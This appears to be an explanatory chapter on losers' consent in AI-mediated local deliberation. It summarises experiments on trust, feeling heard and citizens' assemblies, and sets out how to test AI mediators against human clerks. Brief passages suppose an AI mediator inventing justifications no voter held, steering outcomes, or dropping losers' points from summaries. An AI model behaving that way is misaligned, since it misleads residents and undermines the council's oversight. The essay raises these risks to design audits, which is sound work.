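The residents have voted three to two for the weekday closure, and the council is ready to adopt it. The council still has to tell the shopkeeper, the woman with the carer, and everyone on the street who did not join the group. Whether they accept the decision is a question of losers' consent.

The term comes from the study of elections, where power can change hands peacefully only if the losing side accepts the count. It also suits smaller decisions, because winners tend to call a process fair and accept its result however it came about, so their opinions reveal little about the process. For this reason, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, studied only people on the losing side. If the three winners on the street rate the process 9 out of 10 and the two losers rate it 3, the average is 6.6, even though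 the council has convinced neither of the losers.

People can give losers' consent and keep objecting. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions*, one person explained going along with an unwelcome decision by saying "I'm a rule follower", which could be resignation. Another would honour the result but added, "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes." A council should hope for the second attitude. The shopkeeper can believe the closure was decided properly, keep his van off the street after ten, and still campaign to reverse it.

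### Showing losers the experiences behind a decision

Suyash Fulay, Prerna Ravi and colleagues designed the study in *AI and Collective Decisions* around losers' consent. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online panel, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Everyone voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants. Participants then saw a page with the result for each proposal, which always went against their vote.

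The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Separately, after voting but before learning the result, about half saw a display of other people's experiences.

The display charted people who had done the interview, each shown as a small figure with a pseudonym. A language model predicted from the transcripts how strongly each person would support the proposal, and this prediction set the figure's horizontal position. Its height showed how closely the person's experiences related to the topic. Participants had to open three profiles, one each for people with low, medium and high predicted support. Each profile contained a short life story, interview excerpts and recordings of the person's voice. Participants rated how connected they felt to the person and guessed how that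 person would vote. On average, they opened about four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group differed from people who had neither the interview nor the display. The last column is the sum of the estimates for the display, the interview and their interaction, which for trust is 0.71 + 0.19 − 0.53 = 0.37.

| | Display only | Interview only | Both |
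|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Willing to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The display's effects on understanding and trust are large by the standards of this research. They didn't depend on changing participants' minds about the policies. People who disliked the policies came to trust the process more, even though their support hardly changed.

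The effect on willingness to comply is much less certain (p = .06). The 90% interval is 0.04 to 0.64, and a 95% interval would just include zero. On the separate questions behind this score, people who saw the display were 0.88 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to abide by the specific decisions they had read about. But they were only 0.14 points more willing to adhere to decisions they disagreed with, a difference that could easily be chance. The second question comes closest to measuring losers' consent, so the experiment is better evidence that a display builds trust than that it increases compliance.

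The interview instead made people feel more heard, and they said they had learned more about the topics, even though the interviewer only asked for their own views. It had no detectable effect on trust, understanding or willingness to comply. One participant who had done the interview but not seen the display said that feeling heard depended on the result: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

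The display also raised trust less among people who had done the interview, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53) compared with 0.71 among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more invested and so more disappointed when they lost, which would fit the frustration effect. Recruitment may also have contributed. The researchers invited the interviewed people back after a week but recruited new people for the other groups, so the two sets may have differed in patience or attitudes toward AI.

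This matters for the council because the five residents each wrote a page, so they are more like the people who had done the interview. Displaying their neighbours' experiences might do little to increase the shopkeeper's trust. It could do more for people on the street who took no part in the deliberation, although the participants who gained most in the experiment had at least voted.

### Which experiences help

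People who saw the display rated the other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect, both by 0.58 standard deviations. But they were no more curious about them or willing to interact with them. One participant feared that talking to people with opposing views wouldn't end well for either side. Strangers in an online study never have to meet, but the shopkeeper will see his neighbours every morning, so the council shouldn't expect a display to repair relations on the street.

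Participants also judged some stories more harshly than others. One dismissed profiles that gave an opinion without answering the other side, and disliked "sob stories" as grounds for a broad policy. Another thought a nurse's account of staff shortages was more valid than someone's hope of a personal pay rise. The shopkeeper would probably respond better to a father who has considered the deliveries and explains why his children can't cross the street safely at eleven than to one who merely enjoys the quiet.

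Pseudonyms protected people in the experiment but would not protect five neighbours who know each other's voices. The woman with the carer might want the council's report to include her reasons but not a recording of her describing her illness. The council should ask each resident which passages it may show and to whom, and accept a written version from anyone who prefers it.

### What the experiment leaves open

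Participants who didn't see the display voted and then read the result with a brief explanation that the majority had wanted it. Many real consultations offer people no more than this, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI was necessary. A clerk could have collected the same experiences and read them out at a meeting, and perhaps earned as much trust or more. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the condition with neither interview nor display may have been artificially weak for building social cohesion. They also can't say which part of the display was responsible for its effect, because it combined the chart, the life stories and the recordings.

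A more troubling limit is that nobody could influence the outcome. The researchers had a good reason to fix it, because they wanted to study people who lost and could only compare the four groups if everyone did. But they also had to make the chart match the announced result, so they chose a slanted selection of profiles. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw profiles with an average predicted support of 41% and were told the proposal had failed. Opponents saw profiles with an average of 63% and were told it had passed.

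The display nevertheless raised agreement with a statement about trusting the legitimacy of the votes by 1.47 points on a 7-point scale, the largest increase for any question about trust. One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", but felt reassured after hearing their own recording in the display. The recordings were genuine, though the participant had reason to be suspicious.

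The result resembles the staged hearing in the empty courtroom. Real voices can make people trust a count they cannot check. A council could produce the same effect unintentionally if it asks an AI system for the stories most relevant to a decision it has already made, and the system picks those that support the decision.

With only five residents, the council can avoid this by showing all five accounts and the actual vote. A larger deliberation would need a published rule for selecting accounts, and someone outside the council to check that the selection reflects the range of opinion. The council should also show people the accounts before they vote, when hearing from others can still affect the decision. Several participants in the experiment wanted to vote again after hearing from others.

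### The rest of the street

Most people affected by the closure will only read about the group's work. The Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues tested how such people react when a citizens' assembly has advised on a decision they dislike. It involved no AI, but it is relevant to any group that advises on a decision someone else makes.

Between December 2020 and January 2021, 1,309 Irish adults read about a proposed universal basic income, which would pay every adult €200 a week and replace most other benefits. They said whether they wanted it, and then imagined that the country had decided the opposite. The scenarios varied in whether parliament or a referendum made the decision, whether a citizens' assembly had advised beforehand, and what it had recommended. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 10, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

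| Who decided | Citizens' assembly | Fairness of the process | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Recommendation overturned | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Recommendation honoured | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Recommendation overturned | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Recommendation honoured | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Across parliamentary and referendum decisions, an assembly raised acceptance by 0.58 points when the final decision followed its recommendation. When the decision overturned the recommendation, the assembly raised acceptance by only 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Even then, it made the process seem somewhat fairer, by 0.45 points, compared with 0.96 when the recommendation was followed.

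Every respondent lost, so an honoured recommendation was also one that went against the respondent's wishes. Someone who wanted a basic income learned that a group of ordinary citizens had studied the plan and rejected it. If the recommendation was overturned, the same person learned that those citizens had supported the plan and that parliament or the voters had ignored their advice. The higher acceptance when the government followed the recommendation could therefore come from respect for the assembly's judgment, from the government's respect for the assembly, or from both, so it doesn't by itself show that people reward a government for keeping its word. Respondents in all six conditions were about equally likely to change their minds about the policy, so the assembly doesn't seem to have worked by persuading them.

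If the council adopts the street closure, other shopkeepers will learn that a group of residents considered the matter and decided against them. If it rejects the closure, the losers will be people who wanted it and had the support of most of the group. They will ask why the council bothered to set up the group.

Germann and colleagues found no sign that overturning a recommendation does harm. But in a similar experiment on transport policy in Belgium, people accepted a government's policies less readily when it ignored an assembly than when it had never called one. The difference between the two results may come from the country, the issue or the wording, but the Belgian result gives a council good reason not to ask for a recommendation it is unlikely to follow.

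Governments often don't follow the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations of its citizens' convention on climate and modified another 37%.

The referendum had the larger effect in the Irish experiment, raising acceptance by 1.17 points, but in the Swedish study of a begging ban, a referendum did no better than a council decision. A council could let the whole street vote on the group's proposal, though a majority who rarely need a carer or a delivery might care little about what the losing side would lose.

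The assembly's benefit came from its effect on people with little trust in politicians. It made no detectable difference among those with high trust, even when the decision followed its recommendation. This is encouraging for a council with sceptical residents. However, respondents were reacting to a short text about an imaginary decision, and 40% couldn't correctly recall the outcome. The conclusions were similar among those who remembered everything.

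Other research suggests that people want citizens' assemblies to advise rather than rule. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Bächtiger reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which citizens were very reluctant to give assemblies binding power. However, *Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens' Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places* found that the public in Northern Ireland supported decision-making by an assembly even when they disagreed with the decision, although people with strong ideological views supported it less.

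The council can reasonably keep the final say, but it should state before the group starts what would lead it to depart from a recommendation. Residents can anticipate reasons such as cost, law and safety. If the council gives its reasons only after seeing the result, they will look like excuses.

### Who answers for the AI system

People accept unwelcome decisions more readily from an authority whose motives they trust. An AI mediator has no motives of its own, so residents have to judge those of the supplier that built or adapted the system, the convenor that chose and instructed it, and the public body that will act on the result. In the street example, the council is both convenor and public body. Elsewhere, a charity might convene a deliberation for a ministry and buy the software from a company that neither knows well.

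Suppose the shopkeeper complains that the recommendation doesn't mention his request for deliveries until noon. Who should answer depends on where the request disappeared:

- If the system left it out of the summary of his page, the council must answer to him, because it chose the system and should have let him check the summary. The supplier must explain the failure to the council and find out whether it affected anyone else.
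- If the summary included it and his neighbours turned it down, they owe him their reasons.
- If the group recommended it and the council removed it, the council has to defend that choice itself.

To find out which of these happened, someone needs the shopkeeper's original page, the summary he saw, every draft, the votes and the system's instructions. They also need the exact version of the model, because suppliers update their models and a test on a later version may not reproduce the fault. If nobody kept these records, the supplier can blame the council's instructions, the council can blame the software, and the shopkeeper gets no answer. The council's contract should require the supplier to keep the records, give advance notice of any change to the model and let outsiders test it. The council should not be able to pass his complaint on to a company with which he has no contract.

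The council also needs to defend its choice of supplier. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) warn that the wish to win tenders and cut costs may decide which systems deliberations use. They also worry about dependence on a few large AI companies, which could raise prices or withdraw a model. They consider a deliberation only as trustworthy as the provenance of its tools, so they want clearer information about training data and how models behave. A practical test for the council is whether its staff could finish the process by hand if the system became unavailable halfway through.

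People mean more by accountability than records and contracts. Chwalisz and colleagues draw on Gillian Stamp, who describes accountability as something people feel when they depend on each other's competence and judgment. Unlike a language model, the three residents who voted for the closure will meet the woman whose carer can no longer park outside, and knowing this may have made them think harder about her. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that AI can usefully support this side of deliberation.

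The council should therefore send a person to tell those who lost. An official who signs the decision, visits the shop and listens to an angry shopkeeper for twenty minutes takes personal responsibility in a way that an automated message can't. A system could write a letter as regretful as the managers' explanations in Greenberg's study of pay cuts, but the shopkeeper would be right to wonder whether anyone was sorry.

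### The right to correct one's own summary

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, people who had done the interview could find their own figure on the chart, see which passages others would read, and press a button if they disagreed with the predicted position. They had reason to check, since the model put people on the correct side of a proposal only 82% of the time on average. If its errors are independent, it would put at least one person on the wrong side about 63% of the time (1 − 0.82⁵) in a group of five, the size of the residents' group.

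With so few people, the council can ask residents for their positions instead of predicting them. But summaries can also be wrong, and a resident may not notice an error until she reads her views in the decision. Before anyone drafts a recommendation, the council should send each resident the system's summary of their page, with the original beside it. If a resident corrects the summary, the corrected version should replace it everywhere, and the record should show that it changed.

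Correcting the summary after the vote is harder. If the council amends the summary but lets the decision stand, the woman gets an accurate account of a view that her neighbours never considered. The experiment with outcome control suggested that people benefit from being able to change a result, not only from understanding it. The vote was three to two, so one changed vote would reverse it. The council could promise in advance to reopen the vote if a resident shows, within two weeks, that the group relied on a materially wrong summary. It wouldn't have to reopen it for someone who had only thought of a better argument.

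Members also need a chance to correct the account of what the group said. Facilitators told Chwalisz and colleagues that participants lose energy when an AI system takes over interpreting a discussion. One practitioner described the result as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. The paper recommends treating AI summaries as first drafts for people to question and revise together. Its example is a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that deliberated in seven languages. Members received a summary in their own language at the end of the day, after a facilitator had reviewed it.

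The example is plausible, but one of the paper's authors co-founded Dembrane, the company that supplied the tool, which the paper discloses. The paper also does not compare the assembly with one that used human interpreters and note-takers, so a council should treat the case as a description of good practice, not as proof that the tool works better.

### Reasons that a loser can argue with

Several participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* objected to the explanation they got when they lost, which was in effect that the proposal had passed because most people supported it. "That's not a reason," one said, complaining that the page didn't mention whether the policy was good for business. Others asked for the arguments on the other side, a way to revise a failed proposal, or a sentence or two on why it had failed.

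A majority does explain why the closure passed, and it may be enough to justify adopting it. But it gives the shopkeeper nothing to examine. He can't tell whether his neighbours weighed his deliveries against something important or never thought about them. A more useful notice would be specific:

> The group voted three to two to close the street from ten on weekdays. Two members opposed this because it would cut off a shop's late deliveries and a resident's carer. The group considered closing it from noon instead, but the majority rejected this because most children cross the street between ten and twelve. The council accepts the recommendation but will give the carer a permit. It will review the closure after six months, using traffic counts and the shop's record of missed deliveries.

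The shopkeeper can now dispute the claim about the children, collect evidence for the review, or ask why his supplier can't have a permit as well. He may be angrier than a vague, friendly letter would have made him. But he will be angry about something specific that the council can respond to, and if he accepts the closure, it will be for reasons he could check.

The AI system shouldn't make up these reasons. If the council gives it the result of the vote and asks for a justification, it can easily write a convincing argument that none of the three winners had in mind. The winners should each write a sentence or two on why they rejected the noon closure, and the system can then help combine them. If their reasons conflict, the notice should say so. Perhaps one cares about the children and another only wants a quiet morning, and the shopkeeper would reply differently to each.

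### Improving the process or questioning it

Oleart and Palomo Hernández would see much of this advice as a distraction. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), they criticise technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. They argue that organisers who treat the difficulties of citizens' assemblies as technical ones, such as cost, speed or size, stop asking whether assemblies are a good way to handle political conflict. People take part in assemblies as individuals, while parties, unions and social movements have only a marginal role. AI mediation makes participation even more solitary, and makes it depend on systems that a few companies own.

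Oleart and Palomo Hernández draw their own observations from panels that the European Commission organised in 2023. For a panel on virtual worlds, organisers gave members headsets and avatars, but the online session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel recommended close cooperation with the private sector, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández find unsurprising. Without a similar panel that didn't use the technology, it is hard to know whether the technology influenced the recommendations.

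A stronger example comes from another panel, where organisers used an image generator to create portraits of imaginary people whom a policy on study and work abroad was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel. The portraits were supposed to encourage empathy, but they also made an absent group look present without giving it any say.

Chwalisz and colleagues share some of this criticism, even though Oleart and Palomo Hernández cite earlier work by two of them as part of the problem. They too object to simulated stakeholders, and they say the Habermas Machine's procedure can hardly be called deliberation. But they think careful design can avoid these failures. They judge a tool by whether people keep the ability it supports once the tool is gone, as people who train with an abacus remain good at arithmetic. By that standard, they consider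 transcription and translation almost harmless. They think a first-pass summary has a drawback that may be acceptable, but that handing over the work of making sense of a discussion defeats the purpose of deliberating.

They concede that few tools have been tested this way, so their classification rests mostly on reasoning about likely effects. They also leave most questions about who owns AI to future research, an omission that Oleart and Palomo Hernández complain about. A supplier's co-founder was involved, which illustrates the worry about commercial interests even if the advice is sound.

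The two papers disagree most about whether a group of selected individuals is worth improving. The shopkeeper who opposed the street closure, for example, may get an accurate summary, a full set of reasons and a visit from an official, and still have to fight the closure by himself. A traders' association could pay for its own traffic survey, bring forty members to the review and campaign against the councillors who voted for the closure. People can tolerate losing an election partly because they can organise and try again, and no improvement to the drafting system gives the shopkeeper that chance.

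But organisations can overlook people's needs too. The woman with the carer may not belong to one, and a traders' association won't necessarily care about her parking. Asking her directly can reveal a need that no organised group has taken up. The council can use the residents' group to find such needs, and also invite the traders' association and a local disability organisation to respond before it adopts the recommendation. It should publish their responses beside the group's statement, and let either organisation call for an early review if the closure causes the harm that opponents predicted.

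## Measuring whether legitimacy was preserved

Suppose the council has tried AI mediation on a hundred streets, and the average rating on the feedback forms handed out after each deliberation was 4.4 out of 5. That average doesn't show that residents accept the council's decisions as readily as before, because the council can't tell from it what people were rating, how they would have rated a clerk, or whether the process deserved the score.

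### Seven measures that are easy to confuse

Researchers have measured acceptance in at least seven ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Measure | Sample question for a resident | Who has measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a statement | "Which of these two drafts do you prefer?" | The Habermas Machine researchers |
| Endorsing a statement | "Do you personally agree with this draft?" | The Habermas Machine researchers |
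| Rating the process fair | "Whatever you think of the result, how fairly did the group reach it?" | Lünich and colleagues; Germann and colleagues (without AI) |
| Feeling heard | "Did the others consider what you said?" | *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*; *AI and Collective Decisions*; Li and colleagues |
| Trusting the convenor | "Is the council being honest about how it will use the result?" | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in part (opinions of a campaign organisation) |
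| Saying one will comply | "If the street closes at ten, will you keep your car out?" | *AI and Collective Decisions* |
| Complying | No question: count the cars after ten | Greenberg, in part (employee theft, without AI) |

The shopkeeper's answers could support different conclusions about legitimacy. He might prefer this draft to a worse one but disagree with both, and think the vote was fair but feel that nobody considered his deliveries. He might also distrust the council, promise to keep to the hours anyway, and then break that promise by letting his supplier park outside at eleven.

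The question about fairness covers only part of perceived legitimacy. To find out whether residents also think people ought to accept the decision, the council could ask, "Should people who voted against the closure accept it?" It should ask this after residents know the result, and report the losers' answers separately.

Fulay and colleagues measured more of this list than most, but some of their scores combine answers that are better kept separate. Their score for willingness to comply averages five questions. One is about whether people would view decisions they disliked as "legitimately created", another is about whether they would respect them, and the other three are about whether they would abide by them. People answered all five similarly (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.93), but that doesn't show that the questions measure the same thing. Displaying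 other people's experiences raised answers to the legitimacy question, the most relevant one here, by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions.

Their score for feeling heard has the opposite problem, since its three questions had an alpha of only 0.55. The researchers suspect that they worded one of them badly. The other two also produced different results. The 45-minute AI interview raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by 1.99 points, while the display raised it by 0.11. For "I felt that my input was valuable in this process", the display had the larger effect (0.98 against 0.63), and only the display's effect was significant. Feeling heard evidently differs from feeling that one's input was valuable, so a council that cares about both should ask about each and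 publish the answers separately.

The main experiments with AI mediators did not measure compliance, because participants had no decision to obey. The council could measure it by putting up signs but issuing no fines for the first month, and counting vehicles after ten. Fear of punishment would then explain less of the result. The council should count total vehicles rather than track particular residents, or it will damage the trust it wants to measure.

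### Choosing a comparison

Whether AI mediation preserves legitimacy depends on what people would have thought of the process without the AI. Three comparisons are useful, and a convenor who leaves one out will have trouble interpreting the others.

Groups with no mediator show what people think after simply talking to each other. In the charity experiment, participants with an AI facilitator gave high ratings for feeling heard, but the unfacilitated groups gave slightly higher ones, so the high ratings are not evidence that the facilitator helped.

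Comparing AI-mediated groups with groups that have a competent human mediator shows whether any gain or loss comes from the AI or from having a mediator at all. The human facilitators in Alsobay's experiment, however, were ordinary participants who got the same brief instructions as the AI. Their messages averaged 9 words, compared with 79 for the AI, and 25% of them addressed a particular member, compared with 68% of the AI's. Groups with a human facilitator didn't share significantly more facts than groups without one. Matching a mediator who achieves little is weak evidence that an AI mediates well. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of medical research, similarly argues that if the standard treatment has no effect, finding that a new one differs from it only slightly is meaningless.

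This is another reason to keep the groups with no mediator. *Through the looking glass* describes the US Food and Drug Administration's concern that two treatments may look alike because neither works better than a placebo. If residents rate the clerk's meetings as fairer than unmediated ones, and the AI's meetings about as highly as the clerk's, the council has some evidence that the AI's meetings seem as fair as the clerk's. If all three get the same rating, the AI may be as good as the clerk, or the form may be unable to detect a good mediator.

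Some convenors have no human mediator to replace. Alsobay found that professional facilitators listed on an American website typically charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Parisi and colleagues argue that five-minute meetings almost never have a facilitator, so the realistic alternative to AI is no facilitator. That's a fair argument for a council that has never sent anyone to street meetings, but one that wants to replace its clerk with AI needs to compare the two.

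The remaining comparison separates what a mediator does from what people think it is. Researchers show some people the AI's draft with its true label and others the same draft with a clerk's name on it, and do the same with a draft by the clerk. Suppose these are the average fairness ratings out of 7:

| | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Written by a clerk | 4.8 | 5.2 |

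The AI's drafts score 0.2 points higher than the clerk's under either label, but labeling a draft as the AI's lowers its score by 0.4. With honest labels, the AI therefore scores 5.0 and the clerk 5.2, which makes the AI's drafts look slightly worse. Buying a better model would not remove the label's effect. In a live discussion, researchers could similarly separate the effects of label and conduct by having a person post messages that the AI wrote. Those effects can't be separated in Alsobay's experiment, because groups knew whether their facilitator was a human or an AI, and the two also behaved differently.

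Swapping labels means telling some people something false, so the council shouldn't do it to residents whose street is at stake. Researchers can instead do it with volunteers who judge drafts about an imaginary street and are told the truth afterwards.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Tessler and colleagues quote the original Habermas Machine article as saying that the opportunity lies less in "superhuman" mediation than in deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable". On that view, an AI mediator can be slightly worse than a good clerk, provided it makes up for the loss by reaching groups that no clerk could.

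Medical researchers have a test for this situation, because they often want to know whether a cheaper or gentler treatment works nearly as well as the usual one. They call it a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency (2005) warns that the name is misleading if one takes it literally. The test aims to show that the new treatment is not worse by more than a small amount, the margin, which the researchers fix in advance. For the council, it would work like this:

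1. Choose one main measure, such as how fair the losers think the process was.
2. Decide the largest average loss that would be acceptable, and publish it before collecting any data.
3. Estimate the difference between AI mediation and the comparison, with a confidence interval, which gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.
4. Conclude that legitimacy was preserved, by this measure, only if even the worst loss in that range is smaller than the margin.

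With the usual 5% error rate, step 4 uses the lower end of a 90% interval. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains this choice for the closely related equivalence test, which checks for important differences in both directions. It tests each direction separately at a 5% error rate, so the interval leaves out 5% at each end. Some regulators require the stricter 95% interval.

Finding no significant difference between two conditions doesn't show that they were the same, though researchers often report it that way. An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference if there are too few participants or their answers vary a lot. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.28), but the data also couldn't rule out a difference of more than three beats a minute,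 so the result was inconclusive.

Researchers very often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding made this mistake. A review of remote medical care, *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, found that seven of sixteen articles had tested for a difference, failed to find one and claimed non-inferiority. Alsobay similarly concludes from the lack of significant differences in ratings that participants experienced the discussion similarly whether they had an AI facilitator, a human one or none. That may be true, but tests that fail to find a difference can't establish it.

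### Setting the margin

A margin of 0.2 standard deviations can allow large drops in some people's ratings. On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin is 0.18 points. The average would fall by that much if nine people in a hundred dropped by two points each and nobody else changed. If the whole loss fell on the losers, and they made up two fifths of each group, their average would fall by 0.45 points. The council should therefore apply the margin to the losers' ratings rather than to everyone's.

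Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests checking a margin against what researchers in the same field consider important. It would be inconsistent to call a difference of 0.15 standard deviations noteworthy in one trial and trivial in another. By that standard, a margin of 0.2 looks rather generous here, because political scientists thought an AI penalty of only about 0.15 on Germans' willingness to take part was worth an article.

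Another common rule ties the margin to the benefit of the existing treatment. Researchers take the lowest plausible benefit over a placebo and allow the new treatment to lose at most half of it. If a clerk raised fairness ratings by an estimated 0.3 to 0.7 points over no mediator, the margin could be at most 0.15 points. If the clerk had no demonstrable benefit, the rule would allow no margin, and the council would have to ask whether it needs a mediator.

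Whatever margin the council chooses, it should compare every new version of the system with the same human standard, because small declines between versions can add up. If each of three updates lowered the score by 0.15 points, every new version would be within a margin of 0.18 of the one before, but the last would score 0.45 points below the original.

Careless trials also tend to make an AI look non-inferior, which is the result the council hopes for. If residents skim the drafts or the clerk works poorly that week, the trial understates real differences. Axelsson recommends checking that people delivered and received what the trial was supposed to compare. The council could ask residents to recall the result and one reason for it.

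### An example from the charity experiment

The charity experiment's published figures are useful for trying out the calculation, though its researchers did not design it as a non-inferiority test. In the larger study, 675 people gave an average of 4.5 for feeling heard without a facilitator and 4.4 with either AI facilitator, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If we set the margin at 0.18 and treat all the answers as independent:

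- standard error of the difference = 0.9 × √(1/675 + 1/675) ≈ 0.049
- 90% interval = −0.1 ± 1.645 × 0.049, or about −0.18 to −0.02

The lower end of the interval is −0.181, almost exactly on the margin, so the facilitator narrowly fails. But the averages are rounded to one decimal place, which is too coarse to establish such a narrow failure. The unrounded difference in the sample could be anything from almost 0 to almost 0.2. At 0, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.08 and the facilitator would pass easily, while at 0.2 it would run from −0.28 to −0.12 and the facilitator would clearly fail.

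The answers weren't independent either. The same people rated all three conditions, and someone who gives high ratings in one round probably gives them in others. If the correlation between a person's ratings were 0.5, the interval would narrow to about −0.16 to −0.04. But the three members of a group shared a conversation, so their answers probably resembled each other's. A correlation of 0.3 within groups would, on its own, widen the interval to about −0.20 to 0.00. These correlations are hypothetical. The researchers could calculate the interval properly from the individual ratings, but nobody can do so from the published averages.

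In the original calculation, the whole interval is below zero, which at face value would mean that people felt slightly less heard with a facilitator. With a larger sample, the same average difference could be both a definite loss and smaller than the margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* warns that a treatment can be certainly worse and still technically non-inferior. A council with such a result should tell residents that it found a small loss and considers it acceptable, though they may disagree.

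### How many groups a test needs

Since members of a group influence each other, the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Parisi and colleagues used this formula to plan their tests of whether facilitators increased agreement:

*G* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) ÷ *d*)²

Here *G* is the number of groups, and *z*₁ is larger the stricter the test. A higher chance of detecting a real effect requires a larger *z*₂. The effect size *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect, divided by the standard deviation of the differences between a group's own results in two conditions. Both studies aimed for an 80% chance of detection, which makes *z*₂ 0.842. They allowed for several comparisons by using stricter tests:

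- first study: ((2.394 + 0.842) ÷ 0.35)² ≈ 85.5, so 86 groups
- second study: ((2.241 + 0.842) ÷ 0.19)² ≈ 263.3, so 264 groups

They recruited enough people for both, but had to discard a whole group whenever one member dropped out. Only 68 groups finished in the first and 225 in the second. By the same formula, the chance of detecting the planned effects fell from 80% to about 69% in the first and 73% in the second.

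A non-inferiority test uses the same formula with different inputs. For a one-sided 5% test, *z*₁ is 1.645. Axelsson notes that many researchers recommend a 90% chance of success for such tests, which makes *z*₂ 1.282. To get the effect size *d*, the council now subtracts any loss it expects from the margin and divides the result by the standard deviation. With a margin of 0.18, no expected loss and a standard deviation of 0.9, *d* is 0.2 and the test needs 215 groups. If the council expects a true loss of 0.09, half the margin, *d* falls to 0.1 and the test needs 857 groups.

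These figures assume that every group tries both conditions, as the charity groups did. Residents can't decide on their street's closure twice without the first decision influencing the second, so the council would need separate groups for each condition. If the groups' average ratings had the same standard deviation of 0.9, it would need 429 groups per condition instead of 215 in total. With a hundred streets, fifty for each condition, it could reliably pass the test only with a margin of about half a point, which is a large loss to call acceptable. Several councils could pool their results if they agreed on the questions and the margin first.

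Recruiting extra people makes up for the smaller sample but doesn't recover the views of those who left, some of whom may have disliked the AI. Medical researchers deal with this by analysing everyone in the condition they were assigned to, including people who didn't finish. The council could do the same by asking everyone who leaves to rate the process, and by checking whether its conclusion would still hold if those who didn't answer had given low ratings.

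### What ratings cannot detect

Even a large, careful test of acceptance would not measure whether the process deserved it. Participants in the losers' consent experiment came to trust votes whose results the researchers had fixed in advance, and the charity groups could not see that facilitators might be shifting money between causes. In *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, Valtenbergs and Östling examined 27 online platforms and warn that the way an AI clusters opinions or summarises conversations can threaten participants' agency, and that its efficiency may push minority views aside. Participants who never see a minority view can't take its omission into account when they rate the process.

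The council therefore needs a separate audit by someone who neither supplied nor chose the system. To test for steering, the auditor can compare the decisions of groups randomly assigned to deliberate with or without AI. This should be an equivalence test, because a shift in either direction would matter. If the council decides beforehand to tolerate a difference of at most 15 minutes in average closing times, an interval from 22 to 6 minutes earlier on the AI-mediated streets would fail. The auditor can also give the system an invented set of pages, then reverse everyone's position and see whether the draft reverses too. The test for steering needs its own sample-size calculation, because Parisi and colleagues made one only for agreement.

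Turn-taking is easier to check because the auditor can count each member's contributions and how often the mediator followed them up. In Alsobay's study, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 47% with a human facilitator and 39% with none. Yet participants' ratings of whether they could contribute hardly differed. Counting is therefore worthwhile even when ratings are good, since ratings that barely reflected this improvement could just as easily fail to reflect a decline.

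Participants sometimes notice unequal treatment. One person in Liu and colleagues' experiment wished the facilitator had "targeted all participants for follow up instead of just one or two". Liu and colleagues also report how much ratings varied, since lower variation suggests a more equal experience. The council should also check this variation and find out what happened to anyone whose rating is far below the rest.

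To check summaries, the auditor can list the points in a sample of residents' pages and mark each one as kept, distorted or missing, along with anything the system invented. The auditor should report the results separately for winners and losers, because a low overall omission rate can hide a higher rate among losers. For example, if 500 residents make three points each and the summaries omit 75 of the 1,500, the overall omission rate is 5%. If 60 of those omissions come from the 200 residents who lost, the system dropped 10% of the losers' points and less than 2% of the winners'.

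### What to do with the results

The council can combine the acceptance test with the audit. It should decide what counts as passing each before the deliberations begin.

| | The process passes the audit | The process fails the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance is high | Adopt the result, publish the evidence, and repeat the checks when the model changes | Suspend the result, tell residents what went wrong, and reopen decisions that the fault could have changed |
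| Acceptance is low | Ask the losers what they object to, answer them, and offer a human mediator next time if the AI is the reason | Withdraw the system and run the deliberation again with a different mediator |

Some results won't fit any of the four boxes. If the interval extends beyond the margin but also includes smaller losses, the council doesn't know whether it preserved acceptance. It should say so and collect more data.

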